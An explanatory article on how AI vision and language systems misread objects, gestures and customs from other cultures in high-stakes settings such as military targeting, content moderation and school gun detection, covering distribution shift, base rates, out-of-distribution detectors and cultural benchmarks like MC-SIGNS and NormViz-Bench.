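# How AI systems misread objects, gestures and customs from other cultures when the stakes are high

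## What does it mean for an AI system to misread something across cultures?

A perception system is an AI system that turns images, video, sound or text into a judgement about what is there or what it means. Online platforms use such systems to find hateful posts, schools use them to spot guns on camera, and armed forces use them to help pick out targets. The systems learn from examples, most of which come from a few cultural settings. Cross-cultural misreading happens when a system judges an object, gesture or custom from somewhere else in a way that a local person would know is wrong.

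An AI targeting system could mistake men firing rifles into the air at a village wedding for enemy fighters. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe a similar hypothetical case in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025). In their example, a system trained on data in which the enemy appears as groups of young men with weapons classifies men who are hunting, or celebrating with gunfire, as lawful targets.

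In a similar case that involved no AI, an American AC-130 gunship killed dozens of civilians at a wedding party in Deh Rawod, Afghanistan, on 1 July 2002. Afghan officials claimed, according to the diplomatic-history association ADST, that the only gunfire had been celebratory rifle shots, but US Central Command concluded that anti-aircraft guns had fired on the aircraft. Its summary, which the State Department distributed in USINFO's *U.S. Military Report Says Taliban Hid Guns in Civilian Areas* (2002), confirmed 34 deaths, while the Afghan government listed 48. Investigators found no anti-aircraft weapons at the two compounds they visited, but village elders acknowledged a meeting the day before about firing into the air at weddings and firing at aircraft. On this evidence, the crew may have misread a custom, responded to real fire, or done both.

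### Three ways to get the wedding wrong

A system can fail to recognise something from another culture. If every wedding in its training examples has a white dress and a church, it may recognise a wedding procession in red with drums only as a crowd. This is appearance shift, in which the same kind of thing looks different in a new setting. Participants in a SIPRI workshop worried about a version with worse consequences, involving a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. If the weapon holds its fire when it detects arms above a person's head, it would overlook people who surrender with a different gesture.

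A system can also recognise everything in a scene and attach the wrong meaning to it. For example, it may correctly detect men, rifles and muzzle flashes but wrongly label the scene "hostile". This is meaning shift, and gestures are the clearest examples. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) give the example of crossed fingers, which express a wish for good luck in the United States but are deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women. A sharper camera won't fix this kind of error, because the picture is the same whichever meaning is right.

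The remaining failure is missing context. Even if a system has learned that villagers in a valley fire rifles at weddings, it can't tell from a few seconds of aerial video whether the men it sees are at one. A neighbour would know whose daughter is getting married and when, but the video doesn't show that. At Deh Rawod the gunship crew could locate the source of the fire but, by Central Command's account, could not tell men from women or adults from children. More training data about local customs would improve a system's guess, but it would still need another sensor or somebody who knows to establish whether the men are at a wedding.

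One wrong output can involve all three failures, and someone who sees only the output often can't tell which caused it. A similar distinction is older than AI. In *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) use the art historian Erwin Panofsky's three levels of interpretation: describing what is visible, recognising a familiar symbol, and working out what it expresses about a culture and its history. These levels match the three failures only loosely, since Panofsky's deepest level concerns worldviews and a missing fact may be as simple as a date. But their criticism of existing tests still applies. In one widely used set of questions about images, the questions about a Philippine rice cake cover its name and when people usually sell it, but not whether it has religious significance or who prepares it. A system that could only name the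 rifle could still do well on questions like these.

### How the systems learn, and how to count their errors

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. Developers give it many examples that people have labelled, say as "hostile" or "harmless", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model learns to rely on whatever features separate the labels in those examples. If every group of armed young men in the data is labelled "hostile", youth, grouping and rifles are enough to get the right answer in training, and nothing in the procedure pushes the model to use better evidence of hostility.

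The labels used to judge an AI system's answers are based on human opinions, and they depend on the cut-off researchers choose. For their gesture dataset, MC-SIGNS, Yerukola and colleagues collected about five judgements on each gesture-country pair. They labelled a gesture offensive in a country if at least three people called it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one called it hateful.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. It learns largely from pictures with captions, which say more than labels but still leave a lot out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" without mentioning that 37 people are standing behind a field. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images and text from the web, convey where things are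 in relation to each other. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not make up for the missing information, but explicitly asking annotators for it did help. The study covered space, time, counting and negation in open models that are now several generations old, so it is not direct evidence about customs. People plausibly leave customs out of captions in the same way, though. A wedding guest who posts a picture of the rifles will congratulate the couple, and has no reason to explain to other guests that the gunfire is friendly.

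A classifier usually outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score that is high enough to act on. In the spam filter example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a threshold of 0.5 sends emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the second. Raising the threshold generally leads to fewer false alarms, where the system flags something harmless, but more misses, where it fails to flag something harmful.

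Some false alarms have no cultural cause. TechRepublic's *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun* describes a school's gun detector that mistook a packet of crisps for a weapon. The principal overlooked an update reading "no threat", and armed officers arrived.

Four counts are enough to define the usual measures. Suppose a system watches 10,000 gatherings of armed men, 100 of them hostile (the figures are invented).

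| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and here it is only 90 of 585, about 15%. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the harmful case is among everything the system sees. At a base rate of 1%, a small error rate on an enormous number of harmless gatherings swamps the real finds. In general:

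precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the same system is used where 20% of armed gatherings are hostile, its precision rises to about 82%, although the software hasn't changed. If the base rate stays at 1% but the system is moved to a district where people often carry rifles at weddings and festivals, its specificity might fall from 95% to 70%. False alarms would then rise from 495 to 2,970, and about 3% of flags would be correct. An operator who knows only the original test figures could not predict this.

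Accuracy, which Google defines as the proportion of all classifications that were correct, does not reveal the problem. The system in the table is 95% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

### What "culture" stands for

Yadav and colleagues define culture broadly as the learned behaviours and symbolic systems that shape how people live together. Datasets can't record this directly, so researchers use substitutes. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on language technology, found that 72.8% of the papers it analysed used language as the main substitute, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. Language is convenient because it is always present in the data, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out, but it hides differences among the people who share it. The same paper gives the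 example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

A photograph of a gesture has no language attached, so researchers often use country as a proxy for culture instead. They tend to be open about the compromise. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) calls the choice of country pragmatic, given the datasets available, and concedes that it flattens the diversity within each country. In MC-SIGNS, country is a rougher proxy than it looks, because some countries' ratings come only from people in other countries in the same subregion. Yerukola and colleagues found it impractical to recruit annotators in all 85 countries, so they recruited by United Nations subregion and ended up with people from 51.

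A country label can hide regional differences in customs. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) asked people from five Indian regions about everyday practices. Every region had a consensus answer on 132 questions, but the answer was the same in all five regions on only 52 of them (39.4%). Asked about harvest festival games, people in the South named *jallikattu* and people in Central India named kite flying. Of the eight domains, traffic had the highest agreement and festivals and rituals had the lowest, which is discouraging for anyone building a system that has to interpret ceremonies. The study had only five participants per region and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, so the general picture is more reliable than the exact percentage.

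Two other studies differ on how much country matters. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that values differed nearly as much between demographic groups within a culture as between cultures, with average gaps of 0.306 and 0.354 on one standard survey. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that country explained more of the variation in judgements about social norms than age or gender did. Both results could hold, since one study measured values and the other measured norms. *Whose Norms?* also found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because familiar norms seem more negotiable.

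Practices and meanings also don't follow national borders. The circle of thumb and forefinger that means "OK" to Americans is, according to Yadav and colleagues, deeply offensive in both Turkey and Brazil. Other habits belong to a group within a population. Bruun and Bo, in an article for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warn of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status when migrant workers use them heavily. Country is a reasonable place to start looking for differences, but interpreting the wedding depends on what people do in that valley, which a test result for "Afghanistan" may not show.

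### When a misreading is high-stakes

A travel assistant that recommends crossed fingers to a visitor in Vietnam has misread a gesture, but the likely result is an awkward evening. A use is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm that is hard to reverse and falls on people who cannot easily contest it. All three conditions are matters of degree. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, provided the writer gets an appeal and the post still matters by then. An arrest does damage that a later release only partly repairs. The wedding guests are the most extreme case, since they may never learn that a system classified them and have no one to object to in the minutes when an objection would help.

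The stakes depend on how a system is used, since the same model can caption holiday photographs in one product and sort surveillance footage in another. They also depend on what has to happen between the output and any harm. SIPRI distinguishes autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, from decision-support systems, which recommend a target while a person decides. A misreading by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody acts on the recommendation. But Bruun and Bo note that faster targeting leaves people less time, if any, to catch a flawed recommendation.

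Mistaken identity can be just as serious, but it is a different error. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?* describes a commercial face recognition system that searches a database for the closest match to a picture of a face, then returns that person's name and a confidence score. The system does not have to judge what a gesture or garment means. A wrong match can come from a blurred image, a lookalike in a large database, or a model that is worse at telling apart faces from some groups, and knowledge of local customs would not prevent it. The two errors are easy to confuse because SIPRI uses "misidentification" to mean putting a person or object in the wrong category, such as classing a civilian as a fighter, rather than mistaking one individual for another.

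## Why do models get the meaning wrong, and why do they not notice?

A model learns from a training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of the cases in its data. To see how a new place can differ from it, write x for an input, such as an aerial image, and y for the correct label, such as "hostile" or "harmless". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label, and it splits into two factors:

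P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Appearance shift changes P(x), which is how often each kind of image turns up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In the pure case, appearance shift doesn't change P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, which is what a classifier tries to estimate. The procession in red, for example, was always a wedding. Meaning shift does change P(y|x), as when crossed fingers turn from a good-luck sign into an insult.

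A change in the base rate can have the same effect. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) also factors the joint distribution as P(y) × P(x|y), and uses "label shift" for a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. By Bayes' rule, this normally changes P(y|x) too. So a model can be wrong about the wedding even if customs are the same everywhere, because the new valley has far fewer attackers.

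The split is less clear in real photographs. *GeoNet* (2023) divides the differences between places into how objects look, what surrounds them and how often each label occurs, and all of these can change at once. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that the shift in meaning is undefined for kinds of image that never occurred in training, because the training data contain no P(y|x) for them. Their measure avoids this problem by pairing examples from the new setting with nearby ones from the old.

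### Which kind of shift is more common?

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how to divide a model's loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs, P(x), and changes in how labels relate to inputs, P(y|x). The method trains a second classifier to predict whether an example comes from the old setting or the new one. Examples that the classifier can't reliably assign to either setting are common to both, so the method gives them the most weight and compares the model's errors on them under the old and new labels. Any difference must come from P(y|x), because the inputs match. The method attributes the rest of the loss to P(x).

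In one of their tests, a model predicted from census data whether people had a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education levels, which tend to be higher in Maryland. Their method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(y|x), the relationship between the input data and the outcome. When they put education back in, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Having a job means the same thing in both states, but the relationship changed because the model was missing relevant data. A targeting system that has no data on the date of a wedding has the same problem.

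For tabular data, changes in P(y|x) seem to be the main problem. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) applied the method to census and traffic data. In 169 pairs of settings, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from one setting to the other, and in 87.2% of those pairs, P(y|x) accounted for over half of the fall. An extended version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reached the same conclusion on eight datasets. It also found that algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

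Researchers usually expect meaning shift to be rare in images. Liu and colleagues reason that the pixels hold most of the information needed and that people supply the labels by looking at them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues similarly say in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) that appearance shift prevails in computer vision because good human labels are consistent. That is a fair assumption about cats and trucks, but it fails where people from different places interpret the same thing differently. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) had people in several countries label the same English posts. Labels from culturally distant countries agreed with each other significantly less than labels from random groups of annotators did. The standard argument that meaning shift is rare in images doesn't cover gestures, dress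 or ceremonies, but the 87.2% figure can't simply be applied to them either, because none of these studies measured the balance between meaning shift and appearance shift for them.

### How a detector decides that an image is unusual

An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training distribution in how it looks, how often it occurs or what it means. Engineers often add a detector to catch such inputs. Common detectors use a trained classifier to compute one score for each image and flag the image when the score crosses a threshold.

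Softmax confidence is the simplest of these scores. The classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits of 4.00 for "hostile" and 3.15 for "harmless" become 70% and 30%. The detector uses the larger number as its score and treats a low score as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

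The division removes information about how strongly the image activated the classes. A second image with logits of 0.85 and 0 also comes out at 70% and 30%, although it activated neither class strongly. An energy score keeps this information because it uses the logarithm of the total before the division (with a minus sign, by convention). That logarithm is about 4.4 for the first image and 1.2 for the second, so the detector rates the second as more unusual.

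Detectors based on distance in feature space use an earlier layer of the network, which represents the image as a long list of numbers called features. Developers calculate the average features of each training class and how much the features vary in each direction. The detector then measures how far a new image is from the nearest class average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary.

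Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an image comes from somewhere new. Softmax and energy scores reflect the model's confidence about the classes it was trained on, and distance reflects whether the image's features are atypical. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. They also tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, and the confidence-based scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

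Bigger models learned more of the distinguishing features, but slowly. Another popular approach is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues point out that such models agree more as their training data grow, so this warning weakens as the system improves.

These detectors may detect a new kind of object, but they can't detect a pure meaning shift, in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) doesn't. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that the distribution of any statistic calculated from the inputs alone depends only on P(x), so it can't change unless P(x) does. In that paper's tests, pure changes in P(y|x) had no effect on any monitoring measure. Pooling the scores of many inputs doesn't help either. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which is about ranking shares,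 proves that no such pool beats chance under a strict meaning shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a monitor without labels can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

In practice, moving a system to another country also changes the scenery, so a detector may well raise an alarm. But it would be reacting to the terrain or the clothes, not to what gunfire means there. If developers respond by making the model insensitive to scenery, the alarm may stop while the model still misreads the gunfire.

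Cai and colleagues found something similar when they examined a model that classified land use from satellite images. The new images were taken later and came from a different mix of regions. Most of the standard model's drop in performance came from changes in the inputs. A second model had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart, which reduced that part of the drop. But the part due to changes in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, grew when those features were used as the input, and the second model performed no better than the first.

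### A thousand scenes of armed men

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system's training data contains 1,000 scenes of armed men, of which 700 are hostile and 300 are celebrations. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, the best it can do is assign each scene a 70% probability of hostility. That answer is perfectly calibrated on the training data, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

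Someone then moves the system to a district where only 20 of 1,000 such scenes are hostile. The images look the same, so the softmax confidence is still 70%, the energy and the features are still familiar, and no detector raises an alarm. If the operator acts on anything above 50%, the system flags all 1,000 scenes, and only 2% of the flags are correct.

Suppose festive dress is visible at half of all celebrations and at 1% of hostile scenes. Because it is 50 times more common at celebrations, seeing it divides the odds of hostility by 50, by Bayes' rule. In the new district, the odds fall from 20 to 980 to about 0.0004, a probability of about 0.04%. A model that has learned the cue also divides by 50, but it starts from the training odds of 700 to 300, so its estimate is about 4.5%.

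| | True share hostile in the new district | Model's estimate, cue learned |
|---|---|---|
| Festive dress visible | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| No festive dress | 3.9% | 82% |

The model's estimate for scenes with visible festive dress is more than 100 times too high, but it is low enough that the operator would leave those 490 celebrations alone. In the other 490, people wore everyday clothes or the camera couldn't see what they wore. The model's estimate that these scenes are hostile is now higher than the 70% it would give every scene if it had not learned to use dress as a cue.

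The cue also becomes more common in the images. Festive dress appeared in about 157 of the 1,000 training scenes, compared with about 490 of 1,000 in the new district. Someone who counted it over many scenes could tell that the mix had changed. A detector that scores one image at a time probably wouldn't, because the model already saw festive dress in training. The shift is completely invisible only when the images contain nothing that separates the two cases.

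A vision-language model can also state its confidence in words, and might in principle admit that it doesn't know a custom. But most models were overconfident when *MSQA* (2026) asked them text questions about the cultures of different language communities. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20–50% of the time. The best-calibrated model, GPT-5.2, had an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

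Developers can lower a model's confidence by dividing all its logits by a number greater than 1, a method called temperature scaling. *RegioZH* (2026) tried this on questions about regional varieties of Chinese, where the model GLM often gave high confidence to wrong answers. The method brought GLM's confidence closer to its accuracy, but GLM gave the same wrong answers, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order.

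### Where the wrong probabilities come from

In the example, the model's trouble starts with the 700 hostile scenes in every 1,000. A real dataset could end up with a similar share through the choice of pictures alone, even if every label were correct. Developers collect images and captions from the web and then filter them, often with a model that scores how well each caption fits its picture. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) warns that a filter with an English bias discards many useful pairs in other languages. Suppose such a filter keeps a news agency's photographs of fighters in a valley, with English captions, and drops the wedding albums that local families captioned in Pashto. Most of the remaining pictures of armed men from that valley would then show them as hostile.

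Developers have a reason to filter this way, since it improves scores on the standard tests. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that quality filters which usually raise performance may also reduce the cultural diversity of the data. *No Filter* (2024) reports a similar trade-off and recommends against training only on English pairs. It suggests training on everything and adding a short final round in English, or using a mixture throughout. Translating the captions into English is another option, but it can lose cultural context, for example by turning the name of a particular ceremony into "party".

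Poorly fitting categories cause errors even when pictures from other cultures are available. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most image datasets take their labels from Western lists of objects. The researchers studied Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries. Its "refrigerator" category includes clay pots and cool boxes, and its "bed" category includes a straw mat from Malawi. The researchers used AI models to name the object in each picture and compare that name with the dataset's label. On average, 38.25% of the labels did not match, though this figure is approximate because a model also judged what counted as a mismatch.

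They then took the 100 objects that turned up least often, such as the calabash, and looked for them in the category lists of seven well-known datasets. Of these, 34 were in none of the lists and 33 were in only one. Dollar Street's own list had 5 of the 100, although the objects came from its pictures. A classifier that can choose only from "parade", "protest" and "armed group" cannot label the wedding correctly.

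Nwatu and colleagues propose grouping objects by what people do with them, so that a bed, a mat and a *charpai* (a woven cot from South Asia) all count as things to sleep on. They tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, by retrieving pictures with either the usual label or a description of the function. Using the function instead of the label narrowed the gap in recall between richer and poorer households by a median of 6 percentage points. It also lowered overall recall, partly because CLIP tends to pick out single nouns. For example, it retrieved dishes and cutlery for "an object that cleans dishes and utensils". Prompts that combined the name and the function almost removed the link between income and matching score, but slightly lowered recall for richer households.

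Labelling objects by function helps most when different-looking objects have the same use, and less when one object has several uses. In Dollar Street, charcoal is cooking fuel in a photograph from Togo and toothpaste in one from Malawi, so an annotator has to know the practice to record the right function. To label gunfire by function, an annotator would already have to know whether it was a greeting or an attack.

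Annotators often don't know what the material they label means in other cultures. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), researchers asked people in five countries whether 300 memes, translated into the local language, were hate speech, and used the majority vote in each country as its label. Everyone used a definition based on the United Nations' explanation of hate speech, but average agreement between countries still differed significantly from that of randomly mixed groups. If the researchers had hired annotators in only one country, the dataset would have recorded that country's majority view as the correct answer for all five, and would not have shown that people elsewhere disagreed.

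A shared rule can also make things worse if its writer didn't think of an exception. Suppose a labelling guide defines any group firing weapons as hostile. An annotator from the valley who recognises the wedding still has to mark it hostile, and the model learns the guide writer's assumption. The developers are unlikely to discover the mistake in their own tests, because the people who label the test images follow the same guide, so a model that calls the wedding hostile is scored as correct.

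### Haven't the largest models read about every culture?

Large vision-language models may be less prone to these errors than older classifiers because they also learn from text. A model trained on travel guides, ethnographies and wedding blogs may recognise celebratory gunfire even if its training pictures were lopsided. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) describes an experiment that compared vision-language models built on two language models, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. More Chinese text in the language model's training reduced the Western bias in how the finished system understood images, even when the questions were in English. More pictures also help. In the Google DeepMind study by Wang and colleagues, training on 100 billion examples brought little further gain on many Western-centred tests but larger gains on tests of cultural diversity.

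A model that can describe a custom may still fail to recognise it in a photograph. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other concepts. GPT-5.2 correctly described 90.5% of them when given only the name, but scored 44.6% on naming them from a photograph. In the open models tested, the gap grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest version of Gemma 3, description improved by about 29 points and recognition by about 11.

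The researchers also found only a weak correlation between describing a concept and recognising it (0.177 for GPT-5.2). This is weaker evidence than the gap between the two, because a model that can describe nine concepts in ten has too few failures to measure a correlation well. Nearly 40% of the concepts were food and drink, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the exact figures may not hold for ceremonies or for current systems.

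Teaching a model to recognise a concept didn't connect the picture to what the model had learned from text. Nikandrou and colleagues adjusted three open models so that each could name things it had previously misidentified, such as the *nadaswaram*, a South Indian wind instrument. The corrections nearly always worked on the picture used to make them. But when the researchers asked background questions about the pictured things, such as where people play the instrument at weddings, the models scored below 30%, and most answers were the same as before. Similarly, a targeting model could learn to label a wedding procession correctly and still not use what it had learned from text about gunfire at weddings.

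Models also sometimes mistake danger for celebration. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on pictures of fire. The models identified well-known Western festivals but often gave vague labels to other traditions, and they sometimes took emergencies for celebrations. A model that has learned to associate flames and crowds with festivity can make this error, so simply making it more likely to label scenes as celebrations would not be a safe correction.

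Agreement with local people doesn't always show that a model understands their culture. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared models' ratings of images with those of American and Chinese raters. On Chinese images, the models were much closer to the Chinese raters (an average error of 0.94 points) than to the Americans (1.83). But the models rarely gave any image a low rating, and their lowest scores, around 3, happened to be close to the more lenient Chinese view. Asking them to answer as Americans barely changed this.

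## How well do current models read objects, gestures and customs from different cultures?

Early tests used household objects because people mostly agree on what those are. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and a research model trained on public data. They used 20,455 photographs from Dollar Street and counted an answer as correct if human annotators judged that any of the system's first five guesses matched the label.

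The systems were about 10% less accurate on photographs from households earning less than $50 a month than on those from households earning more than $3,500. (The paper's introduction states this gap in reverse.) They were also about 15 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For a picture of soap from a home in Nepal, all six systems gave food labels, including cheese, a burger and turmeric. For soap in a British home, some labels were closer, such as a sink and a soap dispenser.

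This is appearance shift, and part of it comes from poverty rather than culture, since accuracy also rose with household income within the 2,221 photographs from India. But culture also affects what a training set contains. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for "wedding" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked quite different. A dataset built from English search terms will therefore miss many of the weddings that Hindi speakers post.

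For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, rather than taking pictures from the web. This produced 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each. CLIP recognised 85.8% of the objects in the European pictures and 78.7% in the African ones. The gaps for single objects were often much larger. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region was further from the average than chance would normally produce. CLIP also tended to label houses as religious buildings, particularly in pictures from Asia.

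*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) examines which visual differences matter, using photographs from Dollar Street. CLIP's accuracy on these dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Annotators compared about 14,000 photographs with three examples of the same object that a standard model recognised easily, and used a list of 16 factors to mark how each one differed. Unusual texture was 88% more common among CLIP's errors than among all the photographs, and five times as common in low-income homes as in high-income ones. The other main problems in low-income homes were objects that were partly hidden or badly lit, while image resolution explained very little.

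A further experiment suggests that texture causes some of these errors. A model trained to rely less on texture got 29.3% of the low-income pictures with unusual texture right, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary model. The improvement is small, so most of the errors must have other causes. Some come from the labels. When Gustafson and colleagues sent disputed pictures to annotators in several countries, 83.5% of the judgements on "refrigerators" rejected the label. If a picture of a clay pot is labelled "refrigerator", a system that correctly recognises the pot is marked wrong.

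Today's vision-language models answer in free text and know far more concepts than these older systems. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues note in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* that recent models have improved on the usual tests of cultural knowledge, although those tests mostly use pictures with nothing misleading in them. The regional pattern has been slower to change. In *CultureVLM* (2025), which covers more than 100 countries, models did best on the Americas, followed by Europe and Oceania, and were significantly weaker on Asia and Africa. Asia had the most data of any region in the study, so its low score doesn't come from a few odd questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their recognition worse in most cases.

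### Gestures

Object datasets mainly test appearance shift, while gesture datasets test meaning shift. The MC-SIGNS dataset contains 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Yerukola and colleagues took 181 pairs from sources such as travel advice, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies. These sources list where a gesture offends but rarely mention where it is harmless, so the researchers also asked language models to suggest countries where a gesture might be acceptable. People from the relevant region then judged each pair.

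The annotators had to judge whether a gesture could offend other people, including minorities and older generations, rather than whether it offended them personally. This makes the labels lean toward "offensive", as does the rule that one vote for "hateful" was enough to mark a gesture as offensive. Even by that standard, several models flagged far too many harmless gestures. When GPT-4o was shown a picture of a gesture and asked to rate how offensive it was in a given country, it flagged 87% of the offensive gestures but also 58% of the harmless ones.

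If one gesture in ten on a platform were offensive, only about 14% of GPT-4o's flags would be right. Adding a description of the scene, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community gathering, didn't help. The models that already flagged too much flagged even more, and their specificity fell to between 15% and 33%.

GPT-4o made the opposite error when asked about using a gesture for a friendly purpose. The researchers took ten gestures that have a harmless or positive meaning in the United States and asked about countries where they offend, for example whether a user could wish someone luck in Vietnam with the gesture in the picture. GPT-4o got 82.8% of these questions wrong, so it usually approved a gesture that local people would find offensive. The model may have known the local meaning and not applied it, or the mention of luck may have suggested the American meaning, but the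 test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the same model could give contradictory answers when a platform uses it to check whether a gesture is offensive and a travel assistant uses it to advise whether a user can make that gesture.

The researchers conclude that all the models do better in American contexts. Llama 3.2 11B, an open model from Meta, clearly fits that conclusion, as it was right in 65% of US cases and 48.3% of the others. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. On gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it was right 30% of the time for the United States and 86.7% for the other country. A model that flags most gestures as offensive would produce this pattern even with no information about either country.

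### Two pictures with one difference

Several of the same researchers later tested customs more widely with NormViz-Bench, a benchmark of 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026, *NORMVIZ*). The images in each pair differ only in a detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a ceramic plate decorated with koi. The plate has three fish in one image, which means nothing in particular, and four in the other, which is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

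The model sees one image at a time, together with the name of the country, and labels it culturally meaningful, culturally inappropriate or neutral. The images come in pairs whose labels always differ, and the model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Without this rule, a model could get credit for an image it labeled correctly through a loose association, such as treating any gift in Japan as meaningful. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

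Guessing each label at random would get both labels in a pair right one time in nine, or about 11%. In 63.7% of the pairs, one image is meaningful and the other is neutral, so guessing at random between only those two labels for each image would score about 16%.

Yerukola and colleagues started with written descriptions of customs from three existing datasets. GPT-4o selected the customs that a single picture can show, excluding rules such as "remain humble", and wrote the image descriptions. An image generator produced most of the pictures. For other pairs, an editing model changed one detail of a picture, such as the colour of an envelope, and a few pairs came from real photographs on the web. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed on the labels.

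The researchers tested 21 models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model got both images right. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the model a written description of the scene, first alongside the picture and then instead of it.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
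| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Average of the top 12 models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

Given only the pictures, the best model was right on about a quarter of the pairs, and GPT-4o did no better than tossing a coin. Model size made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Even after fine-tuning on similar synthetic images, the best small model reached only 27.7%.

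OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but searches up to early December 2026 found no NormViz-Bench scores for them. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 are therefore the most recent available and may understate what the best models can do now.

### Missing the offence

The two leading models differ greatly in how well they identify offensive images, which their total scores don't show. Yerukola and colleagues also scored each label separately with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. For offensive images, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 17.9. A model that called every image offensive would score about 31, because offensive images make up 18.2% of the benchmark.

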